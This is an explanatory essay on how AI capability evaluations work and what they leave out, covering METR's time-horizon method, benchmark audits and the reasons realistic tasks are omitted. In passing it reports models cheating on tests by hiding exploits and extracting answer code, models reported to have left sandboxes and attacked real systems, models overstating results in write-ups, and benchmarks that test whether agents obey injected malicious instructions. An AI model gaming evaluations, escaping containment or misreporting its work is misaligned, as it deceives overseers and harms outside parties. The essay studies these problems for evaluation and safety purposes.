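# What AI Capability Evaluations Leave Out, and Why It Matters for Safety

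## What is a capability evaluation, and what is it used to decide?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, such as biology questions, faulty programs to repair or a simulated company network to break into, and scores the results. AI companies test their own models, and government institutes and independent organisations also run evaluations. Carro (2025) notes in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that developers and regulators use the results to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and businesses use them to find out whether it could automate particular tasks.

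Ability is only part of what makes a model dangerous or harmless. A propensity evaluation measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving the person it is working for. A safeguard test measures how well the protections around a model hold up when someone attacks them. Suppose a model can write a convincing phishing email, but never does so unprompted and refuses when a user asks. A capability evaluation should still record that it can write the email, so testers often need to get past the refusals or obtain a version of the model without them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, treats the three kinds of test separately in its guide *Best Practice* (2026). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice tells AI developers to look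 at both propensities and capabilities when they assess risk.

Many capability evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that evaluators run the same way on many models. Most benchmarks use automatic grading, in which a program or another language model scores each result without a human judge. The grader may be a set of tests that a piece of code must pass, or a language model that marks an essay using a detailed marking scheme. When a language model does the grading, the International Network advises checking a sample of its marks against human judgement.

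### How an agent evaluation runs

The simplest benchmarks check a model's answers to questions. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes agent evaluations as tests of whether a model can use tools over many turns, with feedback, to solve complex problems such as debugging software. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, runs an agent evaluation.

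A capability evaluation starts with a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) gives the example of a data conversion job that takes a human expert 56 minutes. The AI agent receives example files and must work out the rules that turn one data format into another, then write a Python script that applies them. It works in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off so that its mistakes can't do damage outside. Software called a scaffold connects the model to its tools. When the model proposes an action, such as running a command, the scaffold carries it out and returns the output, and the model then chooses its next action.

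Before the real test, METR tries the model on a small development set of tasks, picks a scaffold that suits it and fixes spurious failures. This work is called elicitation, which means getting a trained model to show the ability the evaluator wants to measure. Prompts, tools and the amount of reasoning allowed all affect the result. Evaluators have to tune the setup on different tasks from the ones they report, since otherwise they may fit it to the quirks of the test. The International Network counts tuning on the reported tasks among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

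METR then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Each run has limits on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Grading is automatic. When a task yields a score on a scale, Kwa and colleagues convert it to a pass or a fail using a threshold chosen to represent human performance.

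A pass is still provisional at this point, because an agent that can run code can also use it to cheat on the test. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, warns that such tools open up many unintended ways to solve a task. METR searches the records of its runs for signs of cheating, using language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious ones. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to one task to reveal information about the secret tests, and in another task extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. The roughly 1,000 runs of a full evaluation should take about a day, but with repairs and reviews METR typically needs at least one or two weeks.

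### The time horizon

A benchmark score of 60% means little without knowing how hard the tasks were. Kwa and colleagues therefore measure difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled human. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take from one second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length instead.

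They then fit a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. The curve is logistic, meaning S-shaped, and takes this form:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of success, $t$ is the time a human expert needs, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining number, $h$, is the 50% time horizon. When a task takes exactly $h$, the fraction $t/h$ equals one and $p$ comes out at one half, whatever the value of $\beta$. The same curve yields a horizon for any other success rate, and METR (2026) gives the formula in a note on its modelling assumptions:

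$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Take an invented model with a horizon of two hours and $\beta = 1$. Its curve reads as follows.

| Time a human expert needs | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |
| 32 hours | 6% |

This model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its two-hour 50% horizon. That gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If a successor had a 50% horizon of four hours and the same slope, its chance of completing a two-hour task would be 67%, up from this model's 50%, and its chance on an eight-hour task would be 33%, up from 20%. Doubling the horizon is therefore a real improvement, but it doesn't come close to doubling the work one could safely hand over.

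The 50% horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

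People misread the number in several ways. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across two-hour tasks, not the chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone deciding what to delegate needs to know which of these groups a job belongs to, and the horizon doesn't show that.

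The number is also rough. One of the main researchers behind the method, writing for METR (2026), gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimated horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Horizons at high success rates are even harder to estimate. Some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, which the invented curve above would reach at tasks of about two and a half minutes. But that end of the curve depends heavily on the shape the researchers assumed. The same researcher estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length.

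The way evaluators score cheating can matter more than any of this. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated horizon was about 11 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours when they counted as successes, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when they were excluded. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

### Thresholds and safety frameworks

Evaluation results affect releases mainly through developers' own safety frameworks, documents describing how they will manage the risks of more capable models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of these commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of the practices by law. Many frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer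 has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. A threshold might concern how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, or how far it can automate AI research.

A single score is not enough to determine whether a model has reached a threshold. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. Because its own measurement had failed, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This inference is reasonable, but weaker than a clean test result. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR cautions readers against treating the exercise as formal oversight.

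Whether a model has crossed a threshold is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July 2026 models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

For a developer that wants to release a model, the useful finding is often that the model *cannot* do something dangerous. This is much harder to show than that it can. One genuine success proves that a model can do a task under the test conditions. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the prompt was poor, the scaffold lacked a tool, the model refused, or it ran out of budget. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes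 one of the institute's simulated networks that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break through. No model succeeded until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped at a lower budget would have wrongly recorded that no model could do it. Long tasks are the first to exhaust a fixed budget, so this error mostly affects the hardest tasks in a test, where the result is most likely to determine a safety judgement.

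This is why elicitation matters so much to regulators. The EU's code, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods". The methods must match both what potential misusers could manage and how the developer expects people to use the model. Even good elicitation may leave it unclear whether a model has a dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to develop biological weapons. The companies had not shown that the models gave such help, and a developer that required proof would have released the same models without the additional safeguards.

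### Two kinds of validity

Whether a result can support such a decision depends partly on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure. A coding benchmark loses construct validity when models score by finding the hidden answers, because the score then reflects skill at exploiting the test. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examines the construct validity of the time horizon, using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. If the time a human needs is a good measure of a task's difficulty for an AI, tasks that take humans longer should be steadily harder for the AI. They are over most of the range, but difficulty barely rises between about two and 30 minutes. A model therefore gets from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. On this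 evidence, the horizon still tracks something real, but the same proportional increase can reflect different gains in ability.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. Kwa and colleagues checked it by giving agents a small set of real jobs from METR's own software projects. Outside contractors took five to 18 times as long on these jobs as the code's maintainers. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted but were lower than what the maintainers' times predicted. So a two-hour horizon describes work that would take a capable newcomer two hours, though someone who knows the project might finish it in well under half an hour.

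The horizon also depends on the type of work. METR reports that it is 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. Some kinds of work have no measured horizon. Most projects that take people months require collaboration, but as of January 2026 every task in METR's suite was self-contained, and none involved a back-and-forth with a human. The same author considers whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or would need the usual feedback from a manager, and concludes that the question has no right answer without tasks that involve working with people.

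## Which tasks do evaluations leave out, and for what practical reasons?

METR's tasks are all self-contained, which is typical of AI evaluations. Several research teams have counted the tasks in published benchmarks and found few that involve another person and even fewer that involve the physical world. Both kinds of work matter a great deal outside the test, so an evaluation that omits them covers only part of what a model might be able to do. Evaluations leave them out mostly for practical reasons.

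### What the audits found

The broadest count concerns paid work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with 1,016 US occupations. They used O\*NET, a US government catalogue of the tasks and activities in each occupation. They sampled the larger benchmarks until further tasks added little variety, and ended up with 10,288 tasks. A language model then matched each task to fields of work and skills. In a check of 90 tasks, two human annotators and the model agreed about 90% of the time.

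Computing and mathematics dominates the benchmarks, though it accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Management supplies 1.4% of the 19,179 matched examples and law 0.3%. Wang and colleagues class 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital, so the gap isn't explained by managers and lawyers working away from computers. The benchmarks also concentrate on the skills of getting information and working with computers, and include very little interaction with other people, which is part of most jobs. Only two of the 43 benchmarks are mainly social, and only two are mainly physical.

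Because of the sampling, a shopping benchmark with 12,251 tasks counts for about as much in these shares as an office benchmark with 300, so the shares describe the variety of tasks better than their number. A match is also weak evidence that a task is realistic, because a task can count as negotiation even if it contains only a simplified fragment of one.

More importantly, Wang and colleagues measure economic relevance, not safety relevance, and employment figures can't determine how much weight each ability deserves. Few people work in offensive hacking or AI research, yet a model that excelled at either could do great harm, so some of the emphasis on computing is justified on safety grounds. The near-absence of management and interpersonal work is harder to justify, because a large harmful project may also need someone to recruit helpers, coordinate them and deceive outsiders.

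A second audit starts from the list of dangers in the EU's code of practice, which names 13 capabilities and nine propensities for developers to consider. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked 194,955 questions from six well-known question sets against this list. They too used a language model to classify the questions, after comparing its judgements with those of human experts on 597 questions.

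More than 100,000 of the questions bore on a model's tendency to state falsehoods. Very few bore on dangerous capabilities:

| Capability on the EU list | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 |
| Offensive cyber operations | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
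| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Replicating or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

Even the small numbers are probably too high. Of the 277 questions classified as being about physical systems, 245 come from a test of social stereotypes, so the classifier presumably counted questions that only mention such systems in passing.

The zeros apply to these six question sets, not to the whole field. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, and question sets are unlikely to test self-replication anyway. Tests of both abilities existed by then. The task suite of Kwa and colleagues includes seven machine learning research tasks of about eight hours each, and a 2025 benchmark called RepliBench has 86 tasks on self-replication. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that their count also leaves out confidential evaluations commissioned by developers. They do establish that a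 developer couldn't meet the EU's expectations by reporting its scores on the standard question sets.

Benchmarks built for agent safety come closer to testing the dangers, but most still use artificial settings. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 that appeared between April 2023 and March 2026. It classed 34 as sandboxed and four as containerised, a more realistic form of isolation in which the agent uses real tools. One benchmark involved live systems. In 26, the agent had only a fixed, limited set of tools, and 28 relied on rules for scoring. Nine tested groups of agents, all in sandboxes. The three on physical hazards used simulated settings, mostly households. No benchmark tracked how an agent's safety changes over extended use.

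Li and colleagues compared 12 models on four benchmarks to see whether the choice of benchmark matters. The four rankings agreed no better than chance. Some disagreement is expected because the benchmarks cover different risks, but two of them both test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. GPT-5.4 failed essentially every case in the first of these and none of the 50 cases in the second. If an evaluator had left out the first, the model would have appeared immune to such instructions.

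One author assigned the review's risk categories, and no second person coded them independently. Most of the 40 benchmarks it covers measure how agents tend to behave or how well they resist attack, so the review is only indirect evidence about capability tests.

Benchmark developers often don't tell readers about such gaps. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only known risks defined in advance. Only 72 come with a statement of which risks they leave out, so readers of the other 138 have to work out the omissions from the tasks.

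All four audits cover published benchmarks. Developers and governments also run private tests, and those may have fewer gaps, or different ones.

### Five ways METR's tasks differ from real work

Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between METR's tasks and ordinary work.

The first reason is automatic scoring, which restricts the form a solution can take. As a result, tasks are less open-ended and require fewer judgements about what is worth doing.

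None of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, as partners or rivals. Kwa and colleagues expect that adding them would usually make tasks harder, because the agent would have to predict the others' actions and respond in real time.

None of METR's very short tasks and few of its longer ones depend on making good use of a limited resource, such as a budget. This gap extends beyond METR. *AgentAtlas* (2026), an audit of 15 agent benchmarks, found none that reports efficiency as a main score, so an agent can get full marks even if it spends ten times what the job is worth. At most, efficiency appears as a time limit, a cost figure or a side analysis.

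In evaluation tasks, a single mistake seldom ruins the whole attempt. An agent that breaks a program can usually notice the error and fix it before submitting. Kwa and colleagues contrast this with chess, where one blunder can lose the game. Sending a confidential file to the wrong person is similar to such a blunder, because the agent can't undo it.

Finally, the files and servers in a test environment mostly stay as they were until the agent changes them, whereas in real work prices change and colleagues edit the same document.

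Kwa and colleagues also mention that their tasks need far less background knowledge than a typical job in the middle of a larger project. On one of the problems from METR's own software, a maintainer needed 20 minutes. An outside contractor spent 113 minutes on the same problem and produced a fix that scored only 0.25 out of 1, meaning it needed changes before METR could use it. Benchmark designers usually remove the insider's advantage by choosing tasks that a newcomer can complete from the instructions alone.

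These differences matter more for some kinds of work than for others. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes all five and concludes that the benchmark "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers or pose existential risks. This goes too far, because some dangerous work, including parts of hacking and AI research, consists largely of self-contained technical problems, and METR's results are fairly direct evidence about that work. They are much weaker evidence about a job that depends on other people, or one in which a single error is ruinous. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such features by scoring each task for messiness.

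### Why evaluators leave these tasks out

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience", meaning that developers favour tasks that are easy to describe and check. Convenience is part of the explanation, but some obstacles would remain even for an evaluator with plenty of money and patience.

The need for automatic grading rules out tasks that call for judgement before anyone has considered how important they are. If a person needed half an hour to judge each of the 1,000 or so runs in a full METR evaluation, grading a single model would take about 500 hours. A program can grade the runs with almost no human time, provided that someone can write down in advance what counts as success. That is easy for a sorting algorithm but very hard for a decision about whether to close a branch office, which competent managers may disagree about for years.

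A language model can grade more open-ended work, but it also makes errors. Li and colleagues cite evidence that such judges are inconsistent about 40% of the time when the order of the answers changes, and that they score longer answers about 15% too high. Human grading avoids these faults but is hard to scale. When METR tested agents on five real problems from its own software, the maintainers graded each solution by hand.

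Evaluators also have to pay people to attempt the tasks, to measure how long each one takes a human. According to Witkin, the engineers who attempted most of METR's longer tasks earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. At those rates, the 2,529 hours of human attempts would have cost roughly $125,000 to $250,000 before bonuses. Getting three successful attempts at each of 100 month-long tasks, at 167 working hours per attempt, would take 50,100 hours and cost about $2.5 million to $5 million, even if no attempts failed.

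Unforgiving tasks are rare in evaluations partly because human failures make them expensive to measure. METR bases a task's length on successful attempts only, so if each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, an evaluator needs on average $1/q$ attempts to get one usable measurement. For an eight-hour task at $75 an hour, each attempt costs $600. A usable measurement then costs $1,200 on average if half the attempts succeed, but $6,000 if a single slip ruins the work and only one attempt in ten succeeds. Kwa and colleagues say they made few tasks punishing partly to keep down the cost of human attempts.

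Realistic test environments also cost money. ToolEmu, a benchmark in the review by Li and colleagues, uses a language model to imitate the software that the agent operates. A test takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox. But when human reviewers checked the failures that ToolEmu flagged, they found that about 31% were unrealistic.

**Repeatability.** A benchmark can only compare models if each of them faces the same task. This is difficult with real people, because a shop owner who has already heard one model's sales pitch may respond differently to the second. Each model also needs several attempts, because its answers can vary, and a one-off event such as a real company's annual pay negotiation can't be repeated. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions to the same OpenAI model three times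 under each of four conditions. In some conditions, up to 21% of the questions got inconsistent answers.

Evaluators also leave out some ordinary conditions of use to keep their tests stable. Most send their questions through a programming interface, although most people use a chat window, often with web search. Search results change from day to day, so evaluators understandably switch search off, but they are then not testing the product people use. Encarnación and colleagues found that turning on search lowered accuracy by up to eight percentage points.

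Some tasks are hard to test realistically because the test could harm people or require deceiving them. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can talk retired people out of their savings. Participants who know what is coming will be on their guard, so the result may understate the danger. But deceiving them could lose them real money or cause distress that repayment wouldn't undo. Research ethics rules generally require informed consent, with limited exceptions for deception, so evaluators use volunteers with play money or software that imitates a victim. A milder form of the problem arises whenever a test involves outsiders. For example, a company that receives 50 fake enquiries from an AI agent loses working time without having agreed to take part.

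**Law.** Some of the abilities that most worry safety researchers are illegal to use, which limits how evaluators can test them. A company may lawfully invite testers to attack its own network, but nobody can give permission for a test that ends with a working nerve agent. Evaluators therefore break the crime into lawful parts or simulate it. AgentHarm, another benchmark in the review by Li and colleagues, has 110 basic harmful tasks and 104 synthetic tools for carrying them out. Such a test can show whether an agent takes the right steps towards a fraud, but not whether a real bank's fraud department would have stopped the payment.

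Evaluations leave out tasks that depend on real websites, customers or suppliers, because models are tested in a sandbox to keep them from doing damage outside the test. Two cases from 2026 show why evaluators are cautious. Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* reports that a misconfigured test gave Anthropic's Claude models live internet access after they had been told they were in a simulation, and that they then attacked real systems. The Jerusalem Post's *Advanced OpenAI models break into internet, hack other company without direction* reports that OpenAI models left their test environment and reached another company's systems.

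Every connection that makes a test more realistic also gives the model a possible way out. As models get better at breaking into systems, evaluators have to seal their tests more tightly, which narrows the range of tasks they can safely include. Telling a model that its targets are imaginary may be harmless inside a sealed test, but if the seal fails, that instruction could lead the model to attack real systems.

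Evaluations tend to leave out tasks whose results take a long time to appear, because developers want test results before they release a model. METR needs a week or two for a full evaluation, which already leaves little room for setbacks. It may take a year to learn whether a hiring decision was good, and by then the developer may have replaced the model twice. Time pressure also discourages evaluators from observing a single agent for long. Li and colleagues recommend testing agents over at least ten sessions to see whether they drift or lose track of safety instructions as their memory fills up. This takes longer than testing a single session, and the evaluator has to repeat it for every model.

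With more money, evaluators could hire human graders, run longer tasks and build better sandboxes. But they would still have to wait a year to measure a one-year outcome, and some experiments would still be unethical.

### How a real task becomes a test item

An invented example shows how these pressures combine. A packaging company's sales manager spends four months trying to win a contract to supply a supermarket chain with cardboard boxes. The manager knows the supermarket's buyer from an earlier deal and learns over the phone that the current supplier often delivers late. The company sends samples, the manager visits the warehouse, and the two sides haggle over the price and the penalties for late delivery. Two rivals are also bidding. It will take another year to find out whether the contract makes money.

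An evaluator who wants to turn this into a benchmark item might proceed as follows.

1. Write a brief. Every model must start with the same information, so the evaluator collects old emails, past prices and the buyer's requirements in a folder. The late deliveries now appear in a memo, where any careful reader will find them. In the real task, the manager had to know whom to call and what to ask.

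2. Remove the physical parts. The agent can't pack a sample or walk around a warehouse, so a data sheet states that the boxes are strong enough. The possibility that they collapse in a damp storeroom disappears.

3. Replace the buyer. The evaluator uses a simulated user, which is a language model that plays a person in a test. Its instructions include a secret maximum price. It has no boss to answer to and no history with the company, so trust hardly enters into the negotiation. A cheaper version of the item drops the buyer and asks only for a written bid. Suppose the evaluator chooses this version.

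4. Freeze the competition. The folder lists what the rivals charged last year. Neither of them can cut its price in the final week.

5. Shorten the task. Four months become one session, which ends when the agent submits its bid. Nobody will ever learn whether the contract would have been profitable.

6. Make mistakes harmless. The agent can revise its bid as often as it likes, and each new run starts from a clean copy of the folder. In reality, a misplaced decimal point might commit the company to a ruinous price or end its relationship with the buyer.

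7. Write the grader. A bid passes if the price is above the company's cost and no higher than the buyer's secret maximum, and if all the required documents are attached.

Suppose that a box costs 30 cents to make, the buyer's maximum is 40 cents and the order is for one million boxes. One agent bids 38 cents and another bids 34. Both pass. In the real market, the higher bid might have a 20% chance of winning and the lower one a 60% chance. The expected profits would then be:

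$$0.2 \times \$80{,}000 = \$16{,}000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.6 \times \$40{,}000 = \$24{,}000$$

The second bid is worth 50% more than the first, but the grader can't tell them apart because the task no longer includes anything that determines who would have won.

Each step is sensible, and the finished item fairly tests whether an agent can read a folder and prepare a valid bid, which might take a skilled person 40 minutes. But it would be misleading to describe the score as a measure of how well AI can win contracts. Not every change made the task easier. A sales manager who found the requirements unclear could phone the buyer, while the agent has to guess.

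### The omissions and their substitutes

When evaluators leave out a task, they often use an easier one as a proxy. The table lists the main reasons for each omission and the common proxies.

| Omitted task | Main reasons | Usual proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Working or negotiating with other parties | Repeatability, cost, consent | A simulated user, or a version for one agent alone |
| Achieving results that take weeks or years to appear | Short testing periods, cost | An early measurement, or a grade for the plan |
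| Acting in the physical world | Cost, repeatability, risk of injury | A simulator, or written questions about the procedure |
| Persuading real people to act against their interests | Consent and harm, law | Persuading another model, or volunteers with play money |
| Making decisions on which experts disagree | Automatic grading | A question with a fixed answer, or an essay with a marking scheme |
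| Avoiding irreversible mistakes | Cost of human attempts, containment | A sandbox that resets after each run |
| Making good use of scarce resources | Automatic grading of success alone | A limit on time or tokens |
| Work that needs long prior context | Cost, repeatability | A self-contained brief |
| Illegal acts | Law, containment | Imitation tools, a simulated target, or questions about separate steps |
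| Staying reliable over months of use | Short testing periods, cost | A few separate short sessions |
| Answering through a chat product with live search | Repeatability, convenience | The same model through a programming interface, without search |

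## Do the omissions make models look more capable than they are, or less?

Omitted tasks can make a model look more or less capable than it is. The model may fail at much of the work that a test leaves out, in which case its score overstates what it can do, or it may be good at things nobody tested, in which case the score understates it. One can therefore infer little about the model's overall ability from the score alone.

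Suppose a test covers a share $m$ of the tasks that matter for some decision, and the model succeeds on a fraction $p$ of those. Let $q$ be its unknown success rate on the rest. Its overall success rate $s$ is the weighted average of the two:

$$s = mp + (1-m)q$$

If a test covers a share $m$ of the relevant tasks and a model passes a share $p$ of the test, the model's success rate on all relevant tasks lies between $mp$, if it fails every omitted task, and $mp + (1-m)$, if it passes every one. For example, a model that passes 80% of a test covering 30% of the relevant tasks could succeed on anywhere from 24% to 94% of them.

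Readers of benchmark results usually assume, without noticing, that the untested tasks are no easier for the model than the tested ones. Then $q$ can't exceed $p$, and the range shrinks to between 0.24 and 0.80. The assumption is often reasonable, but it lowers only the top of the range, because the model might still fail at everything outside the test.

The assumption that untested tasks are no easier than tested ones matters much more when a model scores badly. If a model passes only 10% of the tested tasks, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 3% to 73%. The assumption narrows that range to between 3% and 10%. A developer who argues that a model is safe because it can't do something dangerous is usually relying on a low score like this, so most of the reassurance comes from the assumption rather than the test.

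Adding more tasks of the kind already in the test barely helps. With 50 tasks, an evaluator can measure an 80% success rate to within about 11 percentage points. More tasks reduce that error but provide no information about $q$. The table shows the effect for a model that passes 80% of the tested tasks.

| What the test covers | Lowest overall success | Highest overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of relevant tasks, sampled with 50 test tasks | 21% | 97% |
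| 30% of relevant tasks, sampled with unlimited test tasks | 24% | 94% |
| The same, if untested tasks are no easier | 24% | 80% |
| 40% of relevant tasks, sampled with unlimited test tasks | 32% | 92% |

METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for recent models noticeably tighter. The new tasks improved the measurement of $p$ for self-contained technical work, but they do not measure how the same models would do in a negotiation.

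In practice nobody knows $m$ either, because there is no agreed list of the tasks that matter. Narrowing the range therefore requires evidence about $q$. There is a fair amount of it, and it points in both directions.

### Evidence that scores overstate ability

Kwa and colleagues tried to estimate how much harder real work is than their test tasks. They listed 16 features that real work often has and clean test tasks lack, and gave each of their longer tasks a messiness score equal to the number of features it had. The features include several differences described earlier, such as irreversible mistakes, as well as unclear criteria for success. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

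They then compared agents' success rate on each task with the rate predicted from its length alone. Each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. If two tasks each take a person an hour, and one scores 2 for messiness and the other 5, agents would succeed about 24 percentage points less often on the messier one.

Messiness accounted for only about a quarter of the variation that task length left unexplained, and messy tasks may have other things in common that make them hard. The relationship also can't stay linear, because going from the average task to a research paper with a messiness score of 15 would subtract about 96 percentage points, putting most predicted success rates below zero. This is good evidence that $q$ is lower than $p$ for messier work, but it can't establish how much lower for the messiest work.

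In a test published in August 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from large open-source software projects and graded its work in two ways. On 38% of the tasks, the model's code passed the automatic tests that the projects' maintainers had written. Reviewers at METR then judged whether a maintainer could accept the work as it stood, and none of what they reviewed was good enough. Typical faults were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. The submissions that passed the automatic tests still needed an average of 26 minutes' work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have spent on the whole job.

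The experiment covered only eighteen tasks, and the model is nearly two years old. Newer models may well write tidier code. The experiment still shows that changing the grader can move a result from 38% to zero with no change in the work. Working code that needs 26 minutes of repairs may still save a developer time, depending on how long it takes to find what needs repair.

Models should also do best on tasks that a program can grade, the kind evaluators favour, because developers can use those tasks for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. One of the researchers behind the time horizon, writing for METR, points out that automatically graded tasks will overestimate real performance unless they are more realistic than the leading companies' training tasks, which is hard to achieve. Epoch AI, a research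 group that tracks trends in AI, found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that progress had recently sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warns that progress on work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much.

METR tested some of that harder-to-verify work in its update of 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. But models still trail human experts on tasks that call for judgement and offer no fast feedback. In one of these tasks, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

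Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, wrote that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. METR itself described them as "borderline-useful", and its wording deserves more weight because its staff did the scoring. The difference matters because "borderline" suggests that a modest improvement would produce something METR could use.

Some of the models' shortfall on this task may come from missing context instead of poor judgement, because METR's researchers know which evaluations already exist and which gaps the organisation wants to fill. That would make the result less alarming for anyone who hopes to use such models, since context is easier to supply than judgement. Missing context doesn't explain the philosophy result as well, because a philosophical argument contains most of what a reader needs to assess it.

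Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested a rarer kind of work by asking models to invent a new way of training AI models. It compared their results with those of a recent human-devised method that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, so a grader who relied on the write-ups would have overestimated the models.

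Unlike the philosophical arguments, this task can be graded automatically, because anyone with enough computing power can measure how well a training method works. The difficulty was instead finding a good idea when each attempt is slow and expensive. This is only one problem, however, and two newer models did better on it without fully solving it. Those models had already been exposed to the human method, so it is unclear how much of their improvement was invention. Evaluators who want to repeat the test need another discovery that is too recent for the models to have been exposed to it.

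### How well do agents do inside OpenAI and Google?

The most dramatic claim that benchmarks overstate capability comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares benchmark results with the daily work of AI companies. Estimates from METR's benchmark of the task length that agents complete with 80% success were 33 times longer than the figure for agents at work inside OpenAI, and 41 times longer than the figure for Google. Naam concludes that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

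The OpenAI figure comes from the November 2026 instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), a pair of posts about how OpenAI's researchers use coding agents. The Google figure comes from the company's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, one of its models. Neither company was repeating METR's experiment, and several differences affect the comparison.

The horizons that Naam attributes to METR's benchmark are estimates, not METR measurements. Naam converts them from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single number. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. METR couldn't obtain a robust horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, and converting scores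 from other benchmarks can't supply that missing measurement.

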